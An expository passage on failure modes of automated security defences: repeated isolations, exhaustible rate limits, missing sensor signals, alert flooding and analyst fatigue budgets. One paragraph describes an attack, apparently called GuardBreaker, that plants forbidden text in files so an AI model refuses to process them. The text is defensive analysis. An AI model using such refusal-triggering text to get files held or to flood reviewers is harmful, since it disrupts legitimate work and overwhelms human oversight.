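Reversible actions limit the harm from a single mistake. Disconnecting a server for ten minutes because of a false alarm does much less damage than erasing it. But an attacker who can repeat the false alarm every ten minutes keeps the server offline indefinitely, and a real intruder may wait until the server reconnects. The system should therefore count repeated actions against the same server and refer the case to a person after a few of them.

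Rate limits stop an attacker from using the defence to shut down a whole network, but an attacker can use up the limit. Suppose a policy may isolate up to 12 machines an hour across four parts of a company. An attacker who provokes 12 isolations in one part leaves the other three without this protection for the rest of the hour. A limit of three for each part would confine the damage, but the policy could then isolate only three machines in a real outbreak that hit one part.

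A missing signal should prompt an investigation, because an intruder may have switched the sensor off or, as at DigiCert, nobody may have installed it. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons. If half a percent of the sensors on 10,000 machines fail each day, that creates 50 cases a day without any attack. An attacker who can disable more sensors can hide one important failure among the rest.

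Microsoft's stacked models handle missing information another way. Many of the lower models give no verdict on a given file, so the top model also receives a marker for each missing verdict and can learn which gaps are suspicious. But an attacker who can stop a lower model from returning a verdict can manipulate these markers. The policy that used one rule for missing alerts and another for an alert count of zero had the same weakness.

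The system should also hold a file for other checks when an AI model refuses to process it, the response GuardBreaker was apparently designed to cause. But someone who can add the same forbidden text to a company's legitimate documents could get them held too, and thousands of such files would overwhelm the reviewers.

Most of these defaults end with a person reviewing the case, and that person's time is limited. If an analyst can review 60 cases in a shift and an attacker creates 600 that look equally serious, a real intrusion among them has only about a 10% chance of review. Alert flooding, which attackers used long before learned policies existed, works the same way.

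Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases, ranking them by risk and setting a "fatigue budget", a maximum number of referrals per analyst in a given period. The system would send the most serious cases at once and postpone the rest. They have not tested the idea with analysts. This approach would help with accidental false alarms, but an attacker could make fake cases look more serious than the real one, or make the real one resemble a group that analysts have already dismissed. The ranking should use signals that are hard to fake, such as the machine's importance in the company's own records.

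The system also needs a default action for cases waiting for an analyst. If it leaves machines connected, flooding the analysts with alerts helps an intruder evade the defence. If it isolates the machines, the same flood takes harmless ones offline. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A hospital might isolate an employee's laptop until somebody has looked at it, but keep its medication system running under closer monitoring.
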